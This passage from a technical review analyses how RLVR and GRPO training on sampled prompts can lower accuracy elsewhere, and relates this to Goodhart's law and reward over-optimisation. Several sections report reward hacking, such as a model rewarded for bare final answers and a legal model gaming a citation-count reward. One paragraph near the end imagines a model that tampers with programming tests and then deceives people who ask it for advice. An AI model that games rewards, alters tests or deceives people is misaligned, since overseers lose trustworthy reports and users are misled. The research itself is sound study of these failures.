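To support their account, Nguyen and colleagues took random pairs of training checkpoints and compared the signed measure on test problems with the change in pass@128. The two were strongly correlated on all four test sets. But both quantities tend to fall as training continues, so checkpoints that are further apart will usually show larger falls in both, even if neither causes the other. The pairs are also not independent, since they come from the same runs.

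They also report that the base model had assigned low probability to the correct answers on problems where accuracy fell. For MATH-500 and Minerva, they compared the 64 problems with the largest gains and the 64 with the largest losses. They used only 16 responses per problem, so some of the losses could be due to chance. A low probability for each written solution also doesn't imply a low success rate, because a problem may have many correct solutions that are individually unlikely.

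Success rates on individual problems can rise and fall while the average improves. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) tracked 1,495 GSM8K problems during GRPO. Mean success rose from 65.5% to 79.8%, yet the success rate on 53% of the problems changed direction at least once by 12.5 points or more. Only 5% had a reversal of at least 25 points, so most of these reversals were modest. If a problem's success rate dips and then recovers, there is no lasting loss.

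### Interference between right and wrong responses

Chen, He and Zhao report little gradient interference in their study of problems that resist training. Nguyen and colleagues measured something different, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

Chen, He and Zhao tested one possible explanation, that correct and wrong responses to a resistant problem share important steps, so penalising the wrong ones cancels the reward for the correct ones. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of correct and wrong responses and treated a negative value as a sign of interference.

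At the start, the two gradients within each hard problem were very similar. During training they came to oppose each other on the problems the model learned, but stayed aligned on the resistant ones. Comparing correct responses with wrong responses from the whole training set showed no clear difference between the two groups of problems.

How to interpret this depends on whether the gradients include the advantage, which Chen, He and Zhao don't specify for this test. If they do, aligned gradients mean that the updates reinforce each other, as Chen, He and Zhao conclude. If they are plain gradients of log-probability, alignment means that the updates conflict, because making the wrong responses less likely also makes the correct ones less likely.

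In either case, the test concerns cancellation between right and wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues measured how updates changed the probability of old correct answers to other prompts. The closest counterpart in the other study is its comparison of correct responses across problems, which is also closer to the kernel κ. In that comparison, the Qwen model's gradients for easy problems were closely aligned, often with a cosine above 0.7. Gradients for the resistant problems had the low similarity described earlier, which does not mean that they conflicted.

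Other results from the same study suggest that training on the resistant problems can harm performance on the rest. In one experiment, Chen, He and Zhao trained a model without these problems until its performance levelled off, then switched to a mixture that was half resistant problems, and validation accuracy clearly dropped. In another, they trained on the resistant problems together with similar problems and subproblems written by GPT-5, and validation pass@16 began to fall after 20 steps. In both cases, training on hard problems harmed performance on others, which is the opposite of the effect described in the winner-take-all account.

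### The dispute over shrinking coverage

Several studies from 2026 reproduce the fall in coverage. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) compares GRPO with two base models over three training seeds and finds that GRPO's lead in pass@k shrinks as k grows, until the base model matches or overtakes it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

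To find which problems accounted for the loss, Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, using three seeds. The losses were concentrated on problems Zhou calls boundary prompts. The base model solves these in less than 10% of attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving them at least once in 256 attempts, which corresponds to success rates between about 0.2% and 10%. Zhou used one set of base-model responses to classify the prompts and another to measure the starting coverage, so that lucky answers in the first set would not inflate the apparent loss.

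When a model solves a prompt 1% of the time, a group of eight responses contains no correct answer 92% of the time. Zhou argues that such a prompt usually provides no signal to preserve its rare correct solutions, while updates from other prompts keep changing the shared parameters. Zhou agrees with Nguyen and colleagues about the source of the harm, but Zhou's explanation doesn't require easy prompts to conflict systematically with hard ones.

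The proposed remedies conflict more than the diagnoses do. SELF trains on prompts where the greedy answer fails and skips the easier ones. Zhou's method does nearly the reverse, applying GRPO only to prompts that the base model solves at least once in eight attempts. On the other prompts, it only penalises departure from the base model, using the reverse KL, which Nguyen and colleagues consider ineffective. Zhou notes that the penalty must act early because it can't restore a solution that the model no longer samples. Both methods improved coverage over GRPO, so it is hard to treat either result as proof that one group of prompts causes the damage. Both also keep the model close to its starting point, which alone might explain some of the benefit.

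Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested this more directly. They sorted problems by how many of eight responses were correct and restricted updates to one group at a time. Updates on problems with no correct responses raised pass@256 above the base model on difficult test sets. Updates on groups with more correct responses lowered it, and higher success rates led to larger declines. This is the best evidence in these studies that training on easier problems reduces coverage on others.

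But the groups also differ in the type of update they produce. When every response to a problem is wrong, an update can only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, whereas updates on easy problems mostly reinforce correct answers. The difference in coverage could therefore come from the type of update as well as the choice of problem. Penalising wrong answers is also not a safe remedy in general. When Nguyen and colleagues tried a method that gives such penalties extra weight, average accuracy began to fall before step 300.

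Chen, Zheng and colleagues also dispute what the fall in coverage means. During ordinary training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. Coverage can therefore fall overall despite real gains on some problems. They attribute the decline to "overtraining". They argue that once a problem yields a correct answer in eight attempts, its pass@256 is usually close to 100%, so further updates on it add almost nothing to coverage but continue to narrow the model's responses. As in the example with two correct solutions, narrowing on one problem can reduce coverage only if it lowers success on another, so their account also depends on interference.

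Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of the training in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. One reason for caution about large-k coverage is that a checker tests only the final answer. In one of the badly reasoned answers that Chen, He and Zhao found, the model gave the correct volume, 32, after treating a three-dimensional region as a square. Lucky answers like this count fully towards pass@256, so losing them lowers coverage without reducing the model's ability to solve problems.

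## Training on few prompts, repeated prompts or one domain

Training on a single prompt gives every other prompt a weight of zero. A small step then raises or lowers average accuracy depending on the sign of that prompt's agreement score. Experiments with one or two prompts have produced both increases and decreases.

### A single problem that lowered accuracy elsewhere

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a GRPO run on a single geometry problem. Over 58 steps, the mean response length fell from 510.7 to 45.7 tokens, mostly in the first 20 steps. Accuracy then dropped from 39.8% to 25.3% on AMC (school competition problems), from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500, and from 30.7% to 21.9% on OlympiadBench. Minerva scores changed little, and AIME 2024 scores stayed near zero.

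The problem's label, 40 degrees, was correct. The checker compared only the final answer with the label, so the model earned full reward for writing 40 with no working. Training made such bare answers more common, and on other problems they are less likely to be right than worked answers.

The researchers call this reward hacking caused by a "poisoned" signal, which is fair in that the developer wanted reasoning and the reward didn't require it. But the benchmarks also score final answers, and the model got worse on them. The run is therefore a case of proxy drift, and of overall drift if MATH-500 is the reference distribution. A larger set of problems would probably have discouraged the shortcut, because the model could not have guessed most of the answers.

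GRPO's division by response length may have sped up the collapse. With this division, each token in a 46-token answer has about 11 times the influence of a token in a 511-token answer with the same advantage.

The study describes six more harmful problems, and at least one of them has a wrong label. The correct answer is $574, the total cost of pills taken over 14 days, but the label is $41, the cost for one day. Training on that problem rewards the wrong answer, so any harm it causes is partly due to the reward error.

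To see how often training on a single problem does harm, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 30 problems, one per run. They called a problem easy if the base model solved it in all eight attempts, hard if it failed all eight, and medium otherwise. The base model scored 64.0% on MATH-500.

| Training problem | Runs | Mean MATH-500 accuracy | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 66.3% | 65.0% and 68.6% |
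| Medium | 10 | 67.3% | 64.6% and 72.0% |
| Hard | 10 | 63.5% | 48.0% and 71.4% |

All 20 runs on easy and medium problems finished with higher scores than the base model, though some of the gains were too small to be meaningful. Elsewhere in the same study, the base model scored 65.0%.

Training on the hard problems had mixed effects. The model never learned three of them, and its MATH-500 accuracy barely changed in those runs. It learned the other seven almost perfectly, but MATH-500 accuracy rose in only four of those runs and fell in three. In those three, AMC and OlympiadBench scores also fell, while Minerva scores rose by 5.5 to 9.2 points. Whether these three runs count as overall or partial drift depends on how much of the reference distribution resembles Minerva.

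### When one or two problems are enough

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same model and got much larger gains. Training on one problem raised MATH-500 accuracy from 36.0% to 73.6% and the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems that included this one gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

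Much of this gain may come from the low starting point. The same model started at 64% or 65% in the 30-problem study, where the best run reached 72.0%. The two studies probably prompted the model or extracted its answers differently. Wang and colleagues say learning the expected answer format may account for most of the improvement from training on some single problems, and for a similarly large part of the improvement from training on the full set. A model can learn the format from one problem and benefit on all the others.

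They also found that training on almost any of the problems they tried raised MATH-500 accuracy by 30 points or more. The exceptions were problems on which the model hardly ever earned a reward. Training on a problem from one area of mathematics, such as geometry, often improved accuracy in others.

When a model was trained on a single problem, its training accuracy approached 100% within 100 steps, but its test accuracy kept rising. For one problem, average test accuracy rose another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Some reward gradient remained because each step used 128 copies of the problem with eight responses each, so even at 99% accuracy, about ten of the 128 groups would contain a wrong answer. Training also included an entropy bonus, which encourages varied output. In a separate run, this bonus alone, with no reward for correct answers, raised MATH-500 accuracy by 27.4 points.

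Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on pairs of problems, each with a hard problem that the model solved about one time in eight and an easy one that it solved about seven times in eight. GRPO therefore assigns its largest positive advantages to the rare correct answers to the hard problem and its largest negative advantages to the rare wrong answers to the easy one. Their main example was the first pair in the table. For comparison, they trained on pairs from the top of Wang and colleagues' ranking of problems by how much the accuracy of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on them varied during training.

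| Training problems | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.9% | 34.5% | 45.8% | 94.3% |
| 1,209 problems | 10.4% | 61.5% | 76.2% | 93.1% |
| First pair, weighted GRPO | 5.1% | 48.0% | 65.6% | 95.5% |
| First pair, standard GRPO | 2.9% | 47.6% | 58.3% | 95.1% |
| Another hard and easy pair, weighted GRPO | 10.7% | 61.2% | 75.1% | 95.7% |
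| Two problems with variable accuracy, standard GRPO | 3.6% | 46.7% | 67.5% | 95.4% |

With weighted GRPO, training on the first pair gave about two-thirds of the full 1,209-problem set's gain on MATH-500 and half of its gain on AMC23, but almost none of its gain on AIME. The other pair of one hard and one easy problem nearly matched the full set on all three tests. Its AIME score may be inflated, because the hard problem in each pair came from AIME 2025. Pang and colleagues removed the first pair's AIME problem from the test but are less clear about whether they removed the others. Leaving a learned problem in a 30-problem test could add up to 3.3 points.

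The difference between weighted and standard GRPO is also doubtful. The weighted version scores a wrong answer as −100 instead of −1, but GRPO's normalisation within each group cancels the change. Pang and colleagues derive this cancellation and attribute the remaining difference to the small constant that prevents division by zero. With groups of eight, that constant changes the advantages by only a few parts in a million. Unless the code differed in some other way, the two runs on the first pair were almost the same experiment run twice, and the 7.3-point gap between them on MATH-500 is mostly chance.

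The most drift-like result in the study is that all four runs trained on two problems with standard GRPO lowered AIME pass@1, from 4.9% to between 2.9% and 4.1%, while accuracy rose on the other tests. This would be partial drift, but the near-repeat ended at 5.1%, so run-to-run variation is hard to rule out.

Coverage was higher after training on two problems than after training on the full set. Every two-problem run ended with pass@64 on MATH-500 between 95.1% and 95.7%, while training on the full set lowered it from 94.3% to 93.1%, as in the studies of shrinking coverage.

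### Reusing prompts

Repeating a prompt also gives it more weight in training. In *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026), the training program stores prompts that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time and reuses them, with new responses each time. Reused prompts can fill up to three-quarters of a batch. Each prompt can be reused up to 15 times, with at least ten steps before each reuse. Over one pass through the data, the model can therefore train on some prompts 16 times and on others only once.

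Baroian and Berger distinguish the true objective over all prompts from the objective on the reused subset, much as the definition of proxy drift does. They warn that training only on the subset could make the model forget problems it had already solved, because the subset's objective does not penalize forgetting them. To reduce the risk, they fill the rest of each batch with fresh prompts.

Baroian and Berger tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B with one training set and on Qwen3-8B with two. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose faster at first than in ordinary training, but levelled off earlier. The faster rise was partly because the model spent less time on prompts it never solved. In two of the three comparisons, the ordinary runs continued for longer and levelled off about two points higher. They suspect that too much reuse caused overfitting. An early plateau is not drift,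 but the averages could hide losses on individual problems.

In a more extreme test, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on the same 32 prompts at every step. It did at least as well as a model trained on 13,000 prompts. They treat this result as invalid because Shao and colleagues had already found that Qwen2.5 models can improve even with random rewards. The same concern applies to the main results of Wang and colleagues and of Pang and colleagues, which also come from Qwen2.5-Math models. However, Wang and colleagues also report substantial gains from training a Llama model on one problem.

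### What decides between help and harm

Label correctness does not separate the helpful problems from the harmful ones. The geometry problem did harm despite its correct label. One of the problems that worked well for Wang and colleagues asks for a wind speed and is labelled 12.8, although the exact value rounds to 12.7. Before training, the model gave 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of its answers and 12.8 in only 6.3%. The reward therefore favoured a slightly wrong answer, but training on the problem still improved accuracy on others.

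The similarity between the rewarded responses and good answers to other problems seems to matter more. The gradient ∇p(x) is computed from the model's correct responses to x, so the agreement score depends on how the model reaches the answer as well as on the problem. In the wind problem, the base model usually got all the main steps right, and its responses differed only in the final cube root. Rewarding the correct ones reinforces working that is useful in other problems. In the geometry problem, training reinforced answering without any working.

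This could also explain why hard problems are riskier. When only one response in eight is correct, it gets a large advantage, even if the model reached the answer by luck or a shortcut. On easy problems, many responses are usually correct, so one lucky guess has less influence. The three hard problems that the model never learned provided almost no reward gradient, which is consistent with their small effect.

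How far the policy moves from the starting model may also matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* compares one example from each of three difficulty levels. The model reached a high reward on the hard problem only after its KL divergence from the starting model had grown much larger than on the other two. But a large change on the training problem does not always harm performance on other problems. Wang and colleagues found that after about 1,400 steps of training on the wind problem, the model's solutions to it mixed correct working with unintelligible text in several languages, yet its answers to test problems remained readable and test accuracy remained high.

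### Training reward that test accuracy does not follow

Training reward can rise without a matching improvement on the test set. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared standard GRPO with a version that, every ten steps, reduced the total change in each weight matrix to its rank-1 component, the strongest single direction of change. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the number puzzle Countdown.

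Standard GRPO reached much higher training rewards than the restricted version but only slightly higher test accuracy, which Ye and colleagues call "implicit reward overfitting". Test accuracy lagged behind the training reward but did not fall, so this is a growing gap and not proxy drift.

Overfitting may not explain the whole gap. The restricted method alters the model every ten steps, which could temporarily lower its training reward. Differences in how the model samples responses during training and testing could also contribute. Ye and colleagues suggest that the effect explains why trained models can fall behind their base models on pass@k at large k. For that to be true, trained models would have to do worse on particular problems, and similar average test scores do not show that.

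### From mathematics to other subjects

Training a model only on mathematics gives every other subject a weight of zero, but the model's scores in those subjects can still rise. Wang and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an easy part and a harder part called ARC-Challenge. Ye and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-7B-R1, which appears to be the same model after RLVR, on tests of instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU and MMLU-Pro) and safety (SafetyBench).

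| Training | Test | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 MATH problems | ARC-Easy | 48.0% | 51.6% | +3.6 |
| 7,500 MATH problems | ARC-Challenge | 30.2% | 32.8% | +2.6 |
| 1,209 DeepScaleR problems | ARC-Easy | 48.0% | 42.2% | −5.8 |
| 1,209 DeepScaleR problems | ARC-Challenge | 30.2% | 29.9% | −0.3 |
| Wind problem only | ARC-Easy | 48.0% | 52.0% | +4.0 |
| Wind problem only | ARC-Challenge | 30.2% | 32.2% | +2.0 |
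| RLVR (Qwen2.5-7B-R1) | IFEval | 78.66% | 78.18% | −0.48 |
| RLVR (Qwen2.5-7B-R1) | MMLU | 74.64% | 74.29% | −0.35 |
| RLVR (Qwen2.5-7B-R1) | MMLU-Pro | 45.01% | 52.93% | +7.92 |
| RLVR (Qwen2.5-7B-R1) | SafetyBench | 78.34% | 77.41% | −0.93 |

The clearest loss is on ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions, where the score fell 5.8 points after training on 1,209 mathematics problems. The same training more than doubled accuracy on MATH-500. A larger mathematics set and a single problem both raised the ARC scores, so neither the subject nor the number of problems explains the loss. Wang and colleagues chose each checkpoint for its mathematics scores, so an earlier or later one might have had a different ARC score. The three losses for Qwen2.5-7B-R1 are smaller than the reported error of one to two points, but its gain on MMLU-Pro is much larger than that error.

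Ye and colleagues argue that the parts of the update outside the rank-1 component protect abilities unrelated to mathematics. When they kept only the rank-1 component of Qwen2.5-7B-R1's total update, its SafetyBench score fell from 77.41% to 73.22% and its IFEval score from 78.18% to 74.64%. But they also scaled that component up to the size of the full update. The scaling could have caused the losses, so the experiment does not establish that the removed parts protect anything.

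### Why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning on one kind of task can largely preserve other abilities that supervised fine-tuning damages. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For each task, they used either GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1 or supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They then tested the models on six benchmarks unrelated to these tasks, covering abilities such as general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

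As GRPO improved the new task, scores on the other benchmarks barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially, most of all after training on mathematics, where even small gains came with sharp losses. These GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. Their results therefore show that GRPO can avoid most forgetting with well-chosen settings, but a badly tuned run could still cause more.

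Their explanation is that many different policies can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model. They illustrate this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits as even or odd. The network still answers with a digit, and any even digit is correct for an image of an even one.

Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the network initially gives "4" a probability of 30%, "8" a probability of 10%, and the odd digits 60% in total. The closest policy that is always right keeps the ratio between the two correct answers, with 75% on "4" and 25% on "8", and its reverse KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.92. Supervised training on the label "8" also makes the network always right, but with a divergence of about 2.30. Reinforcement learning trains on the network's own answers, so it mostly reinforces "4". Even if the network ends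 up always answering "4", the divergence is only about 1.20.

In the digit experiment, the KL divergence on the new task closely predicted how much the network forgot about classifying images of clothing, an earlier task. One curve fit the results from both training methods with an R² of 0.96. In the language models, R² was 0.71.

Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether forgetting depends more on the policy a network ends up with than on the training method. They trained a network with supervised learning on labels chosen to produce the perfectly accurate policy closest to the original one, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning. These results suggest that the choice of target answers causes most of the forgetting in supervised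 fine-tuning.

Lai and colleagues also found in 2025 that reinforcement learning forgets less, and attributed this to its use of wrong answers as negative examples. To test whether the cause was negative examples or training on the model's own responses, Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods with and without each. Methods that used the model's own responses retained more, even when wrong answers were given an advantage of 0 and correct ones 1, so penalties for wrong answers are not necessary for the effect.

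If this relationship holds more widely, limiting the KL divergence on training prompts could protect other prompts more than expected, given that it constrains them only indirectly. But the relationship describes average forgetting across runs that moved the model by very different amounts. It can't be used to predict which problems a model will stop solving, and two GRPO runs with similar KL divergence could have opposite effects on the same set of prompts.

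## When the reward itself is wrong: the comparison with Goodhart's law

Quality can fall on new prompts even if training neglects none of them, because the reward may not measure what the developer wants. Researchers usually discuss faulty rewards as examples of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart originally observed, in 1975, that statistical regularities tend to break down once people rely on them for control.

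### The four variants, applied to a sample of prompts

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. We can apply these to proxy drift by treating average reward over the whole population of prompts as the goal and the sampled objective as the proxy.

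In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for noise. A finite sample of prompts adds noise of this kind. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints, all with a true accuracy of 60%, each on a different random set of 100 prompts. The best score will be about 69% on average, although that checkpoint is no better than the others.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyses a simple case of regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy is the goal plus noise, and the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed. The expected goal then always rises with the proxy. If the goal and the noise have equal variance, the expected goal rises half as much as the proxy. Regressional Goodhart can therefore explain why a score on sampled prompts is too high, but not why the same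 reward falls on other prompts.

Extremal Goodhart fits better, because it covers cases where optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant link this variant to out-of-sample prediction, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to extrapolation. Training on a fixed random subset of prompts follows the same pattern, since reward on the subset and on the whole population tends to rise together at first but can later diverge.

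Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the relationship between proxy and goal. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, pupils take two tests with correlated scores. A teacher trains the test-taking skills that raise scores on both tests, which weakens the remaining correlation. Something similar could happen across subjects. Models that are good at algebra may tend to be good at geometry because both depend on general reasoning. But training on algebra can raise the algebra score through a shortcut that doesn't improve the geometry score, or even lowers it.

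Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. The term could describe a supplier who plants harmful prompts in the training set, but not an ordinary sample of prompts. Gao and colleagues also use it for a policy that actively manipulates its reward, though they thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this.

### Learned rewards that stop tracking quality

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far a policy can optimise a learned reward before quality suffers. Human judgements were too expensive, so they replaced them with those of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised responses against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

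The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The gold score returns to its starting level at twice the distance of its peak under the first formula, and at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak under the second.

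The best-of-n result also helps distinguish this failure from proxy drift. Best-of-n leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so choosing a response to one prompt can't affect the responses to another. The gold score still fell, so reward over-optimisation can occur without interference between prompts.

Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They attribute the fall in gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, a reward model may learn to reward length even when answers are far too long.

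The same pattern appears when a current language model acts as the grader. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research experiments. Each policy's reward came from a grader based on the same model as the policy, and a stronger Claude model served as the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. Training on the weaker grader achieved only 8% of that gain for the stories and 39% for the plans before the expert's scores began to fall.

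Ye and Benton then repeatedly fine-tuned the grader on the expert's written assessments of the policy's latest responses. This recovered the full gain in both settings, with a third as many expert assessments as direct training used for the stories and a tenth as many for the plans. Updating the grader addresses a faulty reward, but it would not correct a poor choice of training prompts.

### Why the true reward turns down

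*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically. It represents a policy as a vector that records how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected reward is the inner product of this vector with a vector of rewards. The vectors for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces.

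Training moves through this shape in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, both rise at first. When the path reaches a face of the shape, it has to turn and follow the face, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

Suppose a model can increase the detail and the padding in its answers, each from 0 to a maximum of 1. The proxy is twice the detail plus the padding, while true quality is twice the detail minus the padding. Gradient steps on the proxy raise detail twice as fast as padding. When detail reaches 1, padding is at 0.5, the proxy at 2.5 and quality at 1.5. From then on only padding can increase, and when it reaches 1, the proxy has risen to 3 and quality has fallen to 1.

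Karwowski and colleagues tested how often such falls occur in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. This figure depends on how they generated the environments and rewards, so it is not an estimate for language models. They also derived a stopping rule that guarantees no fall if the developer knows an upper limit on the angle between the true and proxy rewards. The rule prevented a fall in every test, but it stopped so early that it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

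This geometry can't explain proxy drift when each prompt receives a single response. The shape contains every possible policy, so the responses to each prompt can change independently of the rest, as in the step that Lu and Jiang analyse, and the reward never falls on any prompt.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. In the padding example, quality falls from 1.5 to 1 but ends above its starting value of 0, so this is a Goodhart effect under Karwowski and colleagues' definition but not reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues'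 definition.

Taken literally, this definition can include overall drift. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward on the training prompts and zero on all others. If the base model succeeds half the time on every prompt and training uses a random tenth of the prompts, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is about 0.23. Training then counts as reward hacking if it lowers the average true reward over all prompts, even though the checker makes no mistakes.

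Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a penalty for moving away from the base policy can guarantee that the true reward improves. They recommend measuring the distance with the χ² divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily than the KL divergence. For this guarantee to cover drift, developers would presumably have to measure the distance over the whole reference distribution, not only on the training prompts.

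### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately trained a model on a bad reward. They used GRPO to fine-tune Qwen3-8B on 476 yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended on the length of the response and the number of citations and legal terms in it, but not on whether the answer was correct.

Over training, this proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a true reward (+1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer), which stayed near zero throughout. On 320 held-out questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

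The true reward stayed roughly flat, which obscured most of this damage. Before training, the model answered 90% of the held-out questions and got slightly more than half of those right, for a true reward of about +0.10. After training, it answered only 35 questions, 23 of them correctly, for a true reward of about +0.03. Right and wrong answers both became much rarer, so the two changes nearly cancelled.

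It is unclear whether the model learned to avoid answering. The instructions asked for the answer at the end, and responses were limited to 256 tokens. The reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit, so responses grew until they reached it, and the answer may have been cut off. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle the question, but Sahoo and Shenk leave this to future work. They also trained only one model, with one random seed.

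The failure seems to come from the reward, not the choice of prompts. On the held-out questions, the average response went from 0.06 to 0.61 citations, from 0.09 to 1.08 legal terms, and from 107 to 193 words. The proxy reward therefore almost certainly rose on these questions too, while accuracy collapsed.

### The prompt gap and the reward gap

A training run can suffer from both problems at once. Three measurements separate them, provided that all three use the same scale:

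- the change in reward on the sampled prompts, as training weights them
- the change in the same reward over the full distribution
- the change in true quality over the full distribution

The prompt gap is the first change minus the second, and the reward gap is the second minus the third. Together they add up to the difference between the apparent improvement and the real one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) draws a similar distinction between a trained system falling short of its learning objective and that objective being at best a proxy for the true goal.

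Suppose the reward rises by 0.20 on the sampled prompts and 0.05 over the full distribution, while true quality falls by 0.03. The prompt gap is 0.15 and the reward gap is 0.08. Despite the fall in quality, there is no overall drift, because the reward still rose over the full distribution. The table compares this case with four others.

| Case | Reward, sampled prompts | Reward, all prompts | True quality, all prompts | Prompt gap | Reward gap |
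|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gaps, no overall drift | +0.20 | +0.05 | −0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Reward over-optimisation alone | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.03 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Overall drift, perfect reward | +0.20 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Overall drift, reward too generous | +0.20 | −0.05 | −0.12 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Overall drift, reward too harsh | +0.20 | −0.05 | +0.02 | 0.25 | −0.07 |

Overall drift occurs when the prompt gap is larger than the gain on the sampled prompts. True quality falls when the two gaps together exceed that gain. The prompt gap is negative if the reward rises more on other prompts than on the sampled ones. The reward gap is negative in the last row because the reward does not reflect a real improvement.

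The sizes of the gaps depend on which comparison comes first. In the first row, suppose true quality on the sampled prompts rose by 0.10. A developer could then compare reward with quality on those prompts, which gives a reward gap of 0.10, and attribute the remaining 0.13 to the prompts. The total is 0.23 in either order. The split doesn't prove what caused the loss, since a faulty reward may do more harm on some prompts than on others.

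The common scale is also hard to achieve. In the legal experiment, the proxy reward is a weighted sum of standardised counts and the quality measure is accuracy. Subtracting one from the other would be meaningless, so a comparison can only show whether they move in the same direction.

Training with a learned reward model could also cause overall drift, with the model's average score rising on the training prompts and falling on held-out ones, whatever people thought of the responses. None of the experiments described in this section shows this. In the work of Gao and colleagues and of Ye and Benton, the problem is that the learned score disagrees with the stronger judge's score. A fall in the stronger judge's score on held-out prompts doesn't show a prompt gap unless researchers also score the same responses with the reward used in training.

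The split is harder to apply when reward hacking on some tasks worsens a model's conduct on others. Suppose a model learns to pass programming tests by tampering with them, and then becomes more willing to deceive people who ask it for advice. The prompts have changed from programming tasks to conversations, and the standard from passing tests to honesty. The programming reward is undefined on the conversations, so neither gap can be calculated. This would be proxy drift only if a single reward applied to both kinds of task and decreased on the conversations.

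### What a generalisation bound covers

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves a limit on how far a measured score can be from its true value. In its setting, a developer tests a policy on n prompts with K responses each, and the score includes both a learned reward between 0 and 1 and a KL penalty with coefficient β. Let ℓ be the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The developer clips ℓ to the range from −τ to τ to keep rare responses from dominating the score.

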